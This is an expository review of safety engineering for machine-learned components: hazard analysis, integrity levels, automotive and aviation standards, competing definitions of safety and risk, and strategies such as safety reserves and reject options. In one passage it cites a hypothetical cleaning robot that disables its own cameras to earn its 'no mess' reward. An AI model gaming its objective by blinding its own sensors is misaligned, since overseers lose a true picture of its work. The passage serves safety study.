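# Safety Concepts, Principles and Standards for Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems

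## How safety engineering works, and what a learned component is

Safety engineering is the design and checking of technical systems so that they do not injure or kill people. Its established methods assume that engineers can write down what each part of a machine should do and then check that the part does it. Cars, aircraft, robots and medical devices now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The program that fires an airbag follows instructions that one person wrote and another can read, but a program that finds pedestrians in a camera image relies mostly on training, because nobody has managed to write instructions that do the job well enough.

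In safety engineering, harm means an unwanted outcome severe enough to count as a safety matter, such as injury or death. Risk means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system small enough to follow from start to finish. Its developers published the software and its safety documentation. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and software calculates the time to collision. When that time drops below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network (a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters) trained to find pedestrians. If the network detects one, a second trained model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The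 car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. SMIRK runs in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

### From hazard to safety case

Safety engineering starts with a systematic search for hazards, the conditions or behaviours of a system that could lead to harm. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, applies seven guidewords, among them "loss of function", "less than intended" and "not requested", to each function of a steering or braking system. For emergency braking, "loss of function" means that the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, and "not requested" means that it brakes hard for no reason. Borg and colleagues identified the same two hazards in a workshop on SMIRK and named them missed pedestrian and ghost braking.

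Analysts next assess the risk of each hazard. The car industry's method uses three ratings. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Controllability is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. Analysts rate each hazard in many driving situations, look up the result for each situation in a table, and keep the worst result.

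For SMIRK, missing a pedestrian is a more severe event than ghost braking, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, by causing a rear-end collision, and Borg and colleagues judged that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. An earlier paper on the same system, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), ranked ghost braking as the main hazard. That ranking holds only while the driver is watching the road. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, warn that drivers grow complacent when they think the assistance is smarter than it is, and Brewer and colleagues found that the same hazard can deserve a different rating at a different level of automation.

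The integrity level is the grade that sets how rigorous development must be. Cars have four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (lowest) to D. Below them is QM, which requires ordinary quality management but no special safety work. For example, to handle software errors, the car standard ISO 26262 recommends graceful degradation (shedding functions in an orderly way) at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy at A and B, but highly recommends it at D.

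Engineers then turn each hazard into a safety goal, and the goal into requirements, all of which inherit the hazard's integrity level. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" guards against missed pedestrians and the "only if" against ghost braking. From there Borg and colleagues derived numbers for the detector:

- It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
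- It may raise at most 0.1% false alarms per image within 80 metres.
- In 99% of five-image sequences, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.

A 7% miss rate is less serious than it sounds for a safety device, because the camera delivers ten images a second and a single miss delays detection by only a tenth of a second. Misses in a row matter more. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 7%, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, four times what the sequence requirement allows. The detector would then need a miss rate below 7%. But its misses may well not be independent, since whatever makes a pedestrian hard to see in one image is probably still there in the next.

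All these requirements apply within an operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that a system is designed to work in. SMIRK's domain is deliberately very small. It covers a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Engineers usually draw the path from requirements to tests as a V. The left arm specifies the system, from the whole function down to its smallest parts. The parts are built at the bottom, and each test on the right arm checks the work against the specification at the same level.

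| Level | Left arm: specify | Right arm: check |
|---|---|---|
| Whole function | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Run simulated driving scenarios and see whether the car brakes correctly |
| Architecture | Divide the work among radar, detector, anomaly check, rules and brakes | Join the parts and test them together |
| Component | Set error rates and other targets for the detector | Run the detector on images kept out of training |

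In practice, teams go through the V more than once. When tests exposed limitations in SMIRK, its developers modified the system and tested it again. The V also relies on the left arm specifying each part completely, and such a specification is hard to provide for a learned component.

Testing never brings risk to zero. The developer has to argue that the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, is acceptable. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK's learned component covered only an empty road in perfect weather, but it still required 34 items of documentation, data and test results.

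### The three parent standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which means freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctioning electrical, electronic or software systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis shows that the blade must stop within a second once someone lifts the cover by 5 mm. The risk assessment shows how dependable that response must be, based on whether a failure would sever the operator's hand or only bruise it, and on how often anyone lifts the cover. The example requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2, on a scale from 1 to 4. The standard covers a system from first concept to disposal, and other industries build their own standards on it. Its current edition dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of a third edition,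 which clarifies how the standard treats artificial intelligence, closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2018 edition as the backbone of functional safety in the car industry. The standard covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. A detector that runs exactly as built but overlooks someone in an unusual coat has arguably not malfunctioned. Engineers call such a design limit a functional insufficiency, which is covered by a companion standard, ISO 21448.

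DO-178C is the corresponding standard for aircraft software. It assumes that engineers have already set the safety requirements for the whole aircraft system, and focuses on showing, through plans, reviews, tests and records, that the software meets them. Its integrity levels, called DALs, run in the opposite order to those for cars, with A the most demanding. They depend on how severe the consequences of a failure would be, not on how likely the failure is. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, suggested that severity alone could be used to measure software risk in cars too.

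Committees of experts, many from the industries concerned, write these documents. IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work through national standards bodies, while DO-178C comes from RTCA, a US aviation organisation. Ullrich and colleagues counted 102 standards relevant to the safety of AI in automated vehicles that were in preparation in 2024.

None of these standards is binding by itself. In the United States, carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which set performance tests, but following ISO 26262 is voluntary. A standard gains force when a law, a regulator or a contract relies on it. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration recognised DO-178C as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets its rules. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous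 Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains that European machinery law also makes it easier for manufacturers to show that they comply if they follow certain officially recognised standards. A carmaker can also write ISO 26262 into its suppliers' contracts.

### What training produces

To train a pedestrian detector, developers collect images, mark the pedestrian in each one, and let an algorithm adjust the network's parameters until its outputs agree closely with the marks. They divide the data beforehand. Training data set the parameters. Validation data help the developers compare versions and decide when to stop. Test data stay out of the process until the end and give an estimate of the error rate, the share of wrong outputs, on inputs the model has not seen. (Safety engineers also use the word validation, for checking that a finished system is safe in its intended use. The two senses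 have little in common.)

SMIRK uses a stricter version of this split. Its images come from simulated scenes with eight human figures, and Borg and colleagues divided the figures among the data sets. The developers trained the detector on images of a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress, and tested it on two more figures during development. A separate verification set, for the independent test before release, contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. If every figure had appeared in every set, a good score might have shown only that the network had memorized the figures.

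Even with a careful split, testing measures performance only on data from the same source as the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it can make a measured error rate misleading. SMIRK's simulator catalogue contains no girls and no female road workers, so even a girl crossing a real country road would differ from everything in the detector's training data.

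Salay and colleagues identify four traits of learned components that matter for safety. One is non-transparency, which means that a trained model contains knowledge in a form that people find hard to read. Some models are easier to read than others. A probabilistic weather model may have separate variables for temperature and precipitation, while a neural network's parameters have no such labels. An assessor cannot tell from SMIRK's parameters whether the detector responds to the human shape or to something that happened to appear with it in the simulator.

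A learned component's error rate is practically never zero. Salay and colleagues conclude that designers must assume the component will fail from time to time, and that its measured error rate is only a statistical estimate. According to Adler and Klaes, a safety function at SIL 4 may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks get between one in ten and one in a thousand inputs wrong. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since one misread image does not necessarily make a braking function fail. The standards also do not apply their numerical targets to software. They treat every software fault as systematic, a mistake somebody made that careful development should prevent, so they do not readily accommodate a component that is expected to be wrong at a known rate.

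A training set covers only some of the inputs a system will receive, and dangerous situations tend to be rare in it because they are rare on the road. A programmer would fill such gaps with rules. But "pedestrian" is a human category, and Salay and colleagues point to evidence that rules capture such categories only in part, with examples needed for the rest. Requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall can filter out a few false alarms, but nobody can write a complete list of such requirements.

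Instability under retraining causes trouble later in a product's life. Training can produce different parameters each time, even from the same data, and two versions that behave alike in tests may differ greatly inside. Evidence about one version therefore does not apply to the next. Ullrich and colleagues note that fine-tuning, which trains a general model further for a particular task, also changes the parameters and makes earlier validation obsolete. Suppose SMIRK's detector did badly on the child figure in the verification set and its developers retrained it with more children. They would have to test it again on all the other figures. They would also need a new verification set, because the old one would have influenced the training.

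## What safety means for a learned system

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, so its writer needs to know what "safe" means. Machine learning researchers, standards committees and regulators define it differently, and the same car can be safe under one of their definitions and unsafe under another. Most of these definitions rely on "risk", which has no agreed meaning either. Aven (2010) calls the situation chaotic, with some definitions of risk based on probabilities, some on expected values and others on uncertainty.

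### Risk and missing knowledge

One definition of safety used in machine learning comes from the general study of engineering safety. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles that engineers use to make things safer, and argues that decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to explain them. People decide under risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and under uncertainty when they don't know them or know them only roughly. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives roulette as an example of risk and a choice between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty.

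*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies this idea to learned components and defines safety as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". An unwanted outcome counts as harmful only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so a badly compressed video is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected severity of harm. The uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge that someone could obtain in principle, though perhaps not in practice. Engineers can therefore make a system safer by making the harms they anticipate less likely and by reducing the uncertainty that could lead to harms they do not anticipate.

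### Why a low average loss is not enough

Training already minimises a quantity that statisticians call risk. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, y the correct answer, and h the function that the model computes. A loss function L gives a number for how far the model's answer is from the correct one, and p describes how often each combination of input and answer occurs. The risk of h is its expected loss, the average of L over all combinations, weighted by p:

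$$R(h)=\iint p(x,y)\,L(h(x),y)\,dx\,dy$$

Nobody knows p, so developers minimise the average loss over m training examples instead. This is the empirical risk:

$$R^{emp}_m(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical risk is the error rate on those examples. It approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows, if they come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use. Varshney thinks minimising the empirical risk is enough for a news website choosing its top story, because mistakes hurt nobody and the site can learn from billions of clicks. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) extend his argument to surgical robots and self-driving cars, where minimising the empirical risk is not enough.

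One reason is that the training data may come from the wrong distribution. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of examples that are more common in use than in training. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that this correction assumes an unchanged relation between inputs and correct answers, which developers cannot test. The correction also gives estimates that vary widely unless the two distributions are close. Varshney adds that developers sometimes cannot find out which distribution their examples came from.

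Training data from the right distribution still leave gaps where inputs are rare. In those gaps, the model's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to select some functions over others. That tendency may have little to do with how the world works.

The expected loss is also a long-run average, but a system in use handles a limited number of cases. If a diagnostic model has a true error rate of 5% and a clinic uses it on 20 patients, it will misdiagnose one patient on average. But if its errors are independent, there is about a one in thirteen chance that it will misdiagnose three or more.

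Finally, ordinary loss functions measure prediction error rather than human harm. A detector makes the same prediction error whether it misses a pedestrian ten metres ahead or one far away, but missing the nearer one is much more likely to kill someone. Varshney suggests that the loss may therefore have to depend on the input as well as on the predicted and correct answers. The problem is more practical than fundamental, since developers can choose a loss that reflects injuries if someone can quantify them. But Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes of a typical robot or car, let alone quantify their harm. No choice of loss can make up for images missing from the data, either.

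### A detector trained without snow

Suppose that a pedestrian detector's training and test data contain no snow, and that it misses 7% of pedestrians in the test. The manufacturer then starts selling the car in a region where a tenth of all encounters with pedestrians happen in snow. The measured risk is still 7%, because the test images are the same as before. If the detector does as well as ever in clear weather, its true miss rate is now

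0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × *s*,

where *s* is its miss rate in snow. The result could lie anywhere from 6.3%, if the detector misses nobody in snow, to 16.3%, if it misses everybody. Reweighting the data cannot narrow the range, since there are no snow images to weight. Under Varshney's definition the car is less safe in its new market, even if a later test shows that snow makes no difference.

The detector's output may not reveal an error. Amodei and colleagues report that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their wrong answers. They add that a safety check that relies on a trained model can also fail silently. SMIRK's second model is meant for situations like snow and checks whether an image resembles the training data, but it could also fail silently.

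Now suppose the manufacturer tests the detector in snow and finds it misses 40% of pedestrians there, or 10.3% overall. The test removes most of the uncertainty but raises the measured risk. Varshney's definition does not settle whether the car is now safer, because it includes minimising both risk and uncertainty but not how to weigh one against the other. Hansson concedes that reducing uncertainty is strictly a goal about knowledge. In practice, reducing it is valuable because it improves decisions, and here the manufacturer could stop the car from driving itself in snow. It seems best to say that the test makes the car safer once somebody acts on the result.

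Some of this uncertainty would exist without machine learning. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) discuss a pedestrian about to step out from between parked cars. If no one has specified that parked cars can hide people, the vehicle may approach too fast, whether its software is programmed or trained. Similarly, a programmed detector would have trouble with snow if its engineers had forgotten about it. With a learned detector, the engineers also have to include the missing condition in the training data and label it correctly.

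Amodei and colleagues sort such failures by where the design went wrong. They define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of machine learning systems. In their example, an office cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may learn to disable its own cameras, because the objective was wrong. If the designers know what they want but can check only a few of the robot's decisions, it may throw away somebody's phone. The snow case belongs to a third group, in which the objective is right but the training data are inadequate.

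This scheme helps engineers find the cause of a failure, but it sets no severity threshold or acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer cannot use it to decide whether to sell the car. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems to real cases and finds aspects of those cases that the scheme does not adequately address.

### Can probability express all uncertainty?

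Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists reject his distinction because they think a probability can express any uncertainty, including ignorance. They would say that the manufacturer must have some opinion about snow. If it considers every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the expected miss rate is 50% in snow and 11.3% overall. Safety would then require only that expected harm be low, and the missing exchange rate would no longer matter. Varshney keeps the distinction without arguing for it, but Hansson's earlier paper includes several arguments for it.

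The first is how arbitrary such numbers are. Engineers often have too few measurements of a material's strength to tell which of two standard probability distributions fits it. The two give nearly the same probabilities for ordinary samples but can give very different ones for the very weak samples that cause collapses. The 50% for snow is at least as arbitrary. A manufacturer that expected the detector to work well in snow might have put the overall rate at 8%, and there would have been no data to prove it wrong.

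Hansson also argues that the calculation itself may be mistaken. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, money that could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the result would be a disaster if the analysis were wrong. The Titanic, also believed to be unsinkable, had lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

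A defender of probability can reply that an engineer who fears a mistake in the analysis should assign a probability to that too, and that even a small chance of error might justify the lifeboats. Hansson doubts that a calculation can be accurately adjusted for the possibility that it is itself wrong. The lifeboat story does not settle the disagreement, since both approaches can lead to carrying lifeboats, but it shows the danger of treating a calculated probability as final. Aven goes further in *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, listing as myths the ideas that risk can be expressed by probabilities and that risk equals an expected value.

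The two views can still lead to different designs. One detector might have a measured miss rate of 11.3% in all weathers, while another has a rate between 6.3% and 16.3%, with 11.3% as the best guess. Someone who cares only about expected misses would have no preference. Hansson would choose the first because its risk has tighter bounds.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

The car standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and their definition does not mention epistemic uncertainty. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the definitions in ISO 26262. Harm means physical injury to people, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". ISO 21448 adopts the same definition of safety and applies it to functional insufficiencies. Other industries use similar wording. ISO 14971,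 the risk management standard for medical devices, requires freedom from unacceptable risk and counts damage to property and the environment as harm. In aviation, according to the Swedish Transport Agency (Transportstyrelsen), safety is a state in which risks are reduced and controlled to an acceptable level.

All these definitions allow some risk, but in everyday language "safe" often means free of risk, and that meaning can appear in law. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) describes a German ordinance that requires authorities to withdraw an automated vehicle's permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, this would ban every automated vehicle, but another paragraph of the same ordinance tolerates the general risk typical of local traffic.

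The definition doesn't mention missing knowledge, but the methods behind it do address it. ISO 21448 has engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they judge the remaining risk reasonable, and a competent search would find snow. Nolte, Salem and colleagues count doubt about whether a safety claim holds as part of the residual risk, which brings the standards quite close to Varshney's position. Koopman and Widen are less confident, because roads may present a very large number of extremely rare hazards, in which case no search before release will find enough of them.

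They also criticise the habit of assessing hazards one at a time. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add the risks up, so a car could pass on every hazard and still be dangerous overall. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends adding them up, but leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case.

US regulators apply the idea of unreasonable risk mainly to specific defects, which they can order manufacturers to fix. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every automated car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous without any car having a specific defect that would justify a recall.

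### How much risk is acceptable?

Britain usually treats a risk as unreasonable unless it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. A manufacturer has to keep reducing even a tolerable risk for as long as that is practicable. If snow images are cheap to collect, the manufacturer has to collect them, however good the car's overall record is. Koopman and Widen warn that the rule can also be too lax, because a new technology may have no practicable way of reaching a level of risk that the public would accept. Aven calls it another myth that cost-benefit analysis can verify compliance with ALARP. Such an analysis would have justified removing the lifeboats from Hansson's ship.

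The best-known safety criterion for automated cars is positive risk balance, which means causing less harm than human drivers do. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 as a condition for licensing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that people usually measure it by deaths, but that a fuller comparison would include injuries and perhaps property damage, and would use figures for the roads and conditions in which the car will drive.

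Whether an automated car has a positive risk balance can depend on the conditions chosen for the comparison. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 units of harm per million miles in clear weather and 200 in snow, and that a tenth of all driving is in snow. Their average is 110. An automated car that causes 50 units in clear weather and 600 in snow averages 105. It has a positive risk balance overall, but in snow it is three times as dangerous as a human driver.

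*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes other ways the comparison can mislead. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new robotaxi on good city streets also has an unfair advantage over an average car that is 12 years old and sometimes has a drunk driver. If automatic emergency braking makes a new car much safer and its automated driving then makes it somewhat less safe, the car may still do better than the average even though its owner would be safer driving it by hand.

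The data are often poor as well. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, note that public crash reports on automated vehicles lack the mileage figures needed to calculate a crash rate. Deaths are also so rare that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles before its death rate can be estimated reliably.

Another open question is how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen cite a report that popularised the idea that being 10% safer than human drivers is enough for deployment. They also cite a study in which a car four to five times as safe as a human driver was only tolerable, and broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement.

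### Who is harmed, and how

Koopman and Widen argue that even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not be enough to establish safety, because net risk, the total harm across everyone, leaves out things that people reasonably regard as part of safety.

It does not account for who bears the risk. Koopman imagines that annual US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding automated car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject such cars despite the 30,000 lives saved.

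Judging safety by net risk also excuses reckless behaviour in individual cases. Courts judge a driver by what happened in the case before them, and saving a thousand lives does not entitle a person to kill someone. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computer drivers. Under that standard, a good average would not make a robotaxi's behaviour in one real case acceptable. Another car threw a pedestrian into the path of the robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath.

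Compliance with the law is missing too. Tesla had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen think this would still be unacceptable even if a study showed that it prevented rear-end collisions and reduced harm overall. Some safety problems involve no collision. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, none of which definitively led to an injury.

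Koopman and Widen's proposed definition replaces the single total with a set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. A system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all of them. The constraints can include positive risk balance and protection for pedestrians. They also widen the definition of loss to include harm to society, such as blocking a fire engine. Koopman and Widen drop the usual restriction of a safety case to a given operating environment, because a driverless car has to cope when it leaves that environment unexpectedly. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid dealing with snow by writing "no snow" in the manual, and the car would have to recognise snow and respond acceptably.

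The table applies the definitions to the snow case and to two of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cars. One car halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. The other rolls through stop signs but is assumed to reduce harm overall.

| Definition or rule | Snow added to the detector's use | Half the deaths, twice the pedestrian deaths | Rolling through stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk and low epistemic uncertainty | Less safe until someone tests it in snow | Safer, if every death counts equally | Safer, if the evidence is good |
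| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends on how people judge the risk in snow | Depends on what society accepts | Probably unsafe, because it breaks the law |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Unsafe if snow data are affordable | Unsafe if affordable changes would protect pedestrians | Unclear, because full stops would cause more harm |
| Positive risk balance | Safe if the average beats human drivers | Safe | Safe |
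| Safety constraints | Unsafe unless the car can cope with snow | Unsafe if a constraint protects pedestrians | Unsafe if a constraint requires obeying traffic law |
| Accident as unintended harmful behaviour | An accident if someone gets hurt | No verdict | No verdict, because the behaviour is intended |

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues doubt that the new vocabulary is necessary. They argue that existing definitions of risk already allow a broad notion of harm, which can include damage to things stakeholders value, such as mobility or respect for the law. They think adding the term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. Koopman and Widen had anticipated that people might broaden the old terms instead, but they argue that companies looking for cheap compliance will read a standard as narrowly as they can, so its meaning should be explicit.

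A more serious objection is that constraints can prevent a system from saving lives. Keeping Koopman's hypothetical cars off the road would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. His argument is largely a prediction about what the public will accept, and the public might be wrong. He grants that saving lives overall is good, but suggests starting with cars that meet the other constraints, even if they save somewhat fewer people, and then improving them.

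One could instead keep a single total and give some deaths more weight, for example by counting a pedestrian's death twice. Varshney's definition allows this because it lets society decide how much each harm counts. Koopman objects that nobody can agree on the weights, and that any single score lets gains in one group's safety offset losses in another's. But with constraints, somebody still has to decide how much extra danger to pedestrians is too much.

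## Four safety strategies applied to machine learning

Möller and Hansson sort their 24 safety engineering principles into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney proposed machine learning counterparts for all four, choosing them mainly to reduce epistemic uncertainty. Some fit much better than others.

### Inherently safe design

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, filling an airship with helium, which does not burn, removes the fire hazard of hydrogen. Equipment that keeps hydrogen from igniting also reduces the risk of fire, but the hydrogen stays on board and the equipment may fail.

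Varshney wants to remove a model's reliance on accidental patterns in its training data. A complex model will use any pattern that improves its score, including patterns that will not hold once the model is deployed. Developers can allow only interpretable models, such as a short list of if-then rules, so that a person can read the model and delete a suspicious pattern. They can also leave out input features that do not cause the outcome. Ordinary training does not aim for interpretability or causal features, so developers have to restrict the functions it may choose from. This may reduce accuracy on test data that resemble the training data, but it gives developers a better idea of what the model will do when the data change.

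Varshney and Alemzadeh give an example from IBM's personnel department, where no lives were at stake. A model had to predict which employees would resign within six months, and its developers insisted on readable rules. Some rules depended on contracts that required people to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. That pattern fitted the past but would not continue, and a neural network could have used it without anybody noticing.

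Many researchers prefer to train a complex model and explain it afterwards. One method varies an input slightly many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count this as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make predictions. An explanation may fail to show that a pedestrian detector relies on shadows, and even if it does show this, the detector will keep relying on them until somebody changes it.

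*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless lists such explanations under inherently safe design. It also calls them incomplete estimates of the model and cites work in which simple changes to an image produced inconsistent explanations. Varshney and Alemzadeh have the better argument, because an explanation can help a developer find a hazard but doesn't remove it.

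Interpretable models work best on data with few, meaningful features. A person can judge whether a field in a personnel file, such as years since the last promotion, is a cause, but nobody can go through the pixels of a camera image and remove those that are not causes. Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, thought the field was "far from reaching" inherently safe AI and concentrated on other strategies. Even a readable detector would still miss some pedestrians, so the comparison with helium overstates the safety that interpretability provides.

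### Safety reserves

If a rope breaks at 1,000 kg and its user never hangs more than 200 kg on it, it has a safety factor of 5 (the ratio of the two loads) and a safety margin of 800 kg (the difference). This reserve allows for things the engineer does not know, such as how worn the rope is.

In Varshney's version, θ stands for what the developers do not know about the conditions of use, for example whether it will be day or night. R(h, θ) is the risk of model h under those conditions. R\*(θ) is the risk of the best model that anyone could have trained had they known θ. Developers then choose the model that minimises either the worst ratio or the worst difference:

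$$\max_{\theta}\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_{\theta}\bigl(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\bigr)$$

The ratio corresponds to the safety factor and the difference to the safety margin, except that a rope should have a large reserve and a model should have a small score. Suppose a manufacturer has to choose between two pedestrian detectors, and nine tenths of encounters with pedestrians happen by day:

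| | Error by day | Error by night | Average error | Worst ratio (factor) | Worst difference (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 1% | 4% | 1.3% | 1 | 0 points |
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 2.5 | 6 points |
| Model B | 3% | 4% | 3.1% | 3 | 2 points |

Model A is better on average and when the models are compared by their largest ratio of actual to unavoidable errors, but Model B is better when they are compared by the largest difference. By day, B makes three times as many errors as are unavoidable, but that is only two extra errors per hundred encounters. At night, A makes two and a half times as many as are unavoidable, which is six extra per hundred. The difference seems the better guide for missed pedestrians because it shows how many more people are missed.

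Yet in a thousand encounters A would make 19 errors and B would make 31. If the manufacturer is sure about the share of night driving, choosing B means more errors overall. B makes sense if the manufacturer is unsure, since B makes fewer errors on average once more than a quarter of encounters happen at night. It may also make sense if the manufacturer does not want people who walk at night to bear most of the danger. Varshney also prefers minimizing the worst case to minimizing the average when a model will be used on only a handful of patients.

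Comparing a model with the best achievable one prevents conditions in which every model does badly from dominating the choice. In dense fog, for example, every detector may do badly, so a developer who minimised only the worst error would consider only fog. However, a good score does not prove that a model is safe. If the best achievable error in fog is 40%, a detector with 40% error gets a perfect score there. These objectives keep a model close to the best one available, but they do not provide a margin against failure as a rope's reserve strength does.

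They are also hard to calculate. Developers rarely know the best achievable error, and the maximum covers only the conditions they thought of, so a condition they missed, such as snow, would have no influence on the choice.

Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest that the expected harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else. If all misses were equally harmful, a detector that missed 4% of adults could then miss at most 5% of children. This is the kind of constraint that Koopman and Widen want, but a developer could meet it by making the detector worse at finding adults.

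In their 2019 paper, Mohseni and colleagues instead use "safety margin" to mean the gap between a model's performance on its training data and its performance in use. They propose to narrow it with robustness techniques, such as training on images with added noise or altered colours. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians both on its training data and in use has no gap, so this margin is even less like a rope's. The techniques are still useful, though not always in combination. The later taxonomy cites a finding that the best training methods for one kind of distribution shift can make a model less robust to another.

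### Safe fail

A system fails safely if it stays safe when it stops doing its job. An electrical fuse melts and cuts the current. A dead man's switch stops the train if the driver lets go.

The usual machine learning counterpart to safe fail is the reject option. The model gives no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, and a person reviews the case. With a higher threshold, the model makes fewer errors but the person has more cases to review.

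Confidence is hard to measure. A classifier divides inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the border between two regions is the decision boundary. Developers often treat inputs close to the boundary as doubtful and inputs far from it as clear. This works where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary there runs through the area where the two kinds of example overlap. Where there are no examples, the boundary depends only on the learning algorithm's built-in assumptions, called its inductive bias, and an input can be far from it by accident. If a pedestrian detector's training data included no one carrying a mattress, the detector may place an image of such a person far inside the "no pedestrian" region and report high confidence. The 2019 paper by Mohseni and colleagues cites evidence that one common family of neural networks becomes arbitrarily confident as inputs get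 further from the training data.

Varshney therefore recommends having a person review every case with a rare combination of features, even when the model's confidence is high. The IBM data included an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and no one similar. The developers had people examine such cases.

For images, developers first have to build a detector for out-of-distribution inputs. According to the taxonomy, these detectors do much worse when an image shows something new but resembles the training data than when it looks obviously different. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) adds that researchers usually test these detectors by having them distinguish one standard image dataset from another. A good result does not guarantee any limit on how often a detector will miss unfamiliar images on the road.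 Developers can also run a network many times with parts of it randomly switched off and measure how much its answers vary. One such system for a steering network needed 128 runs per image, which is slow for a moving car.

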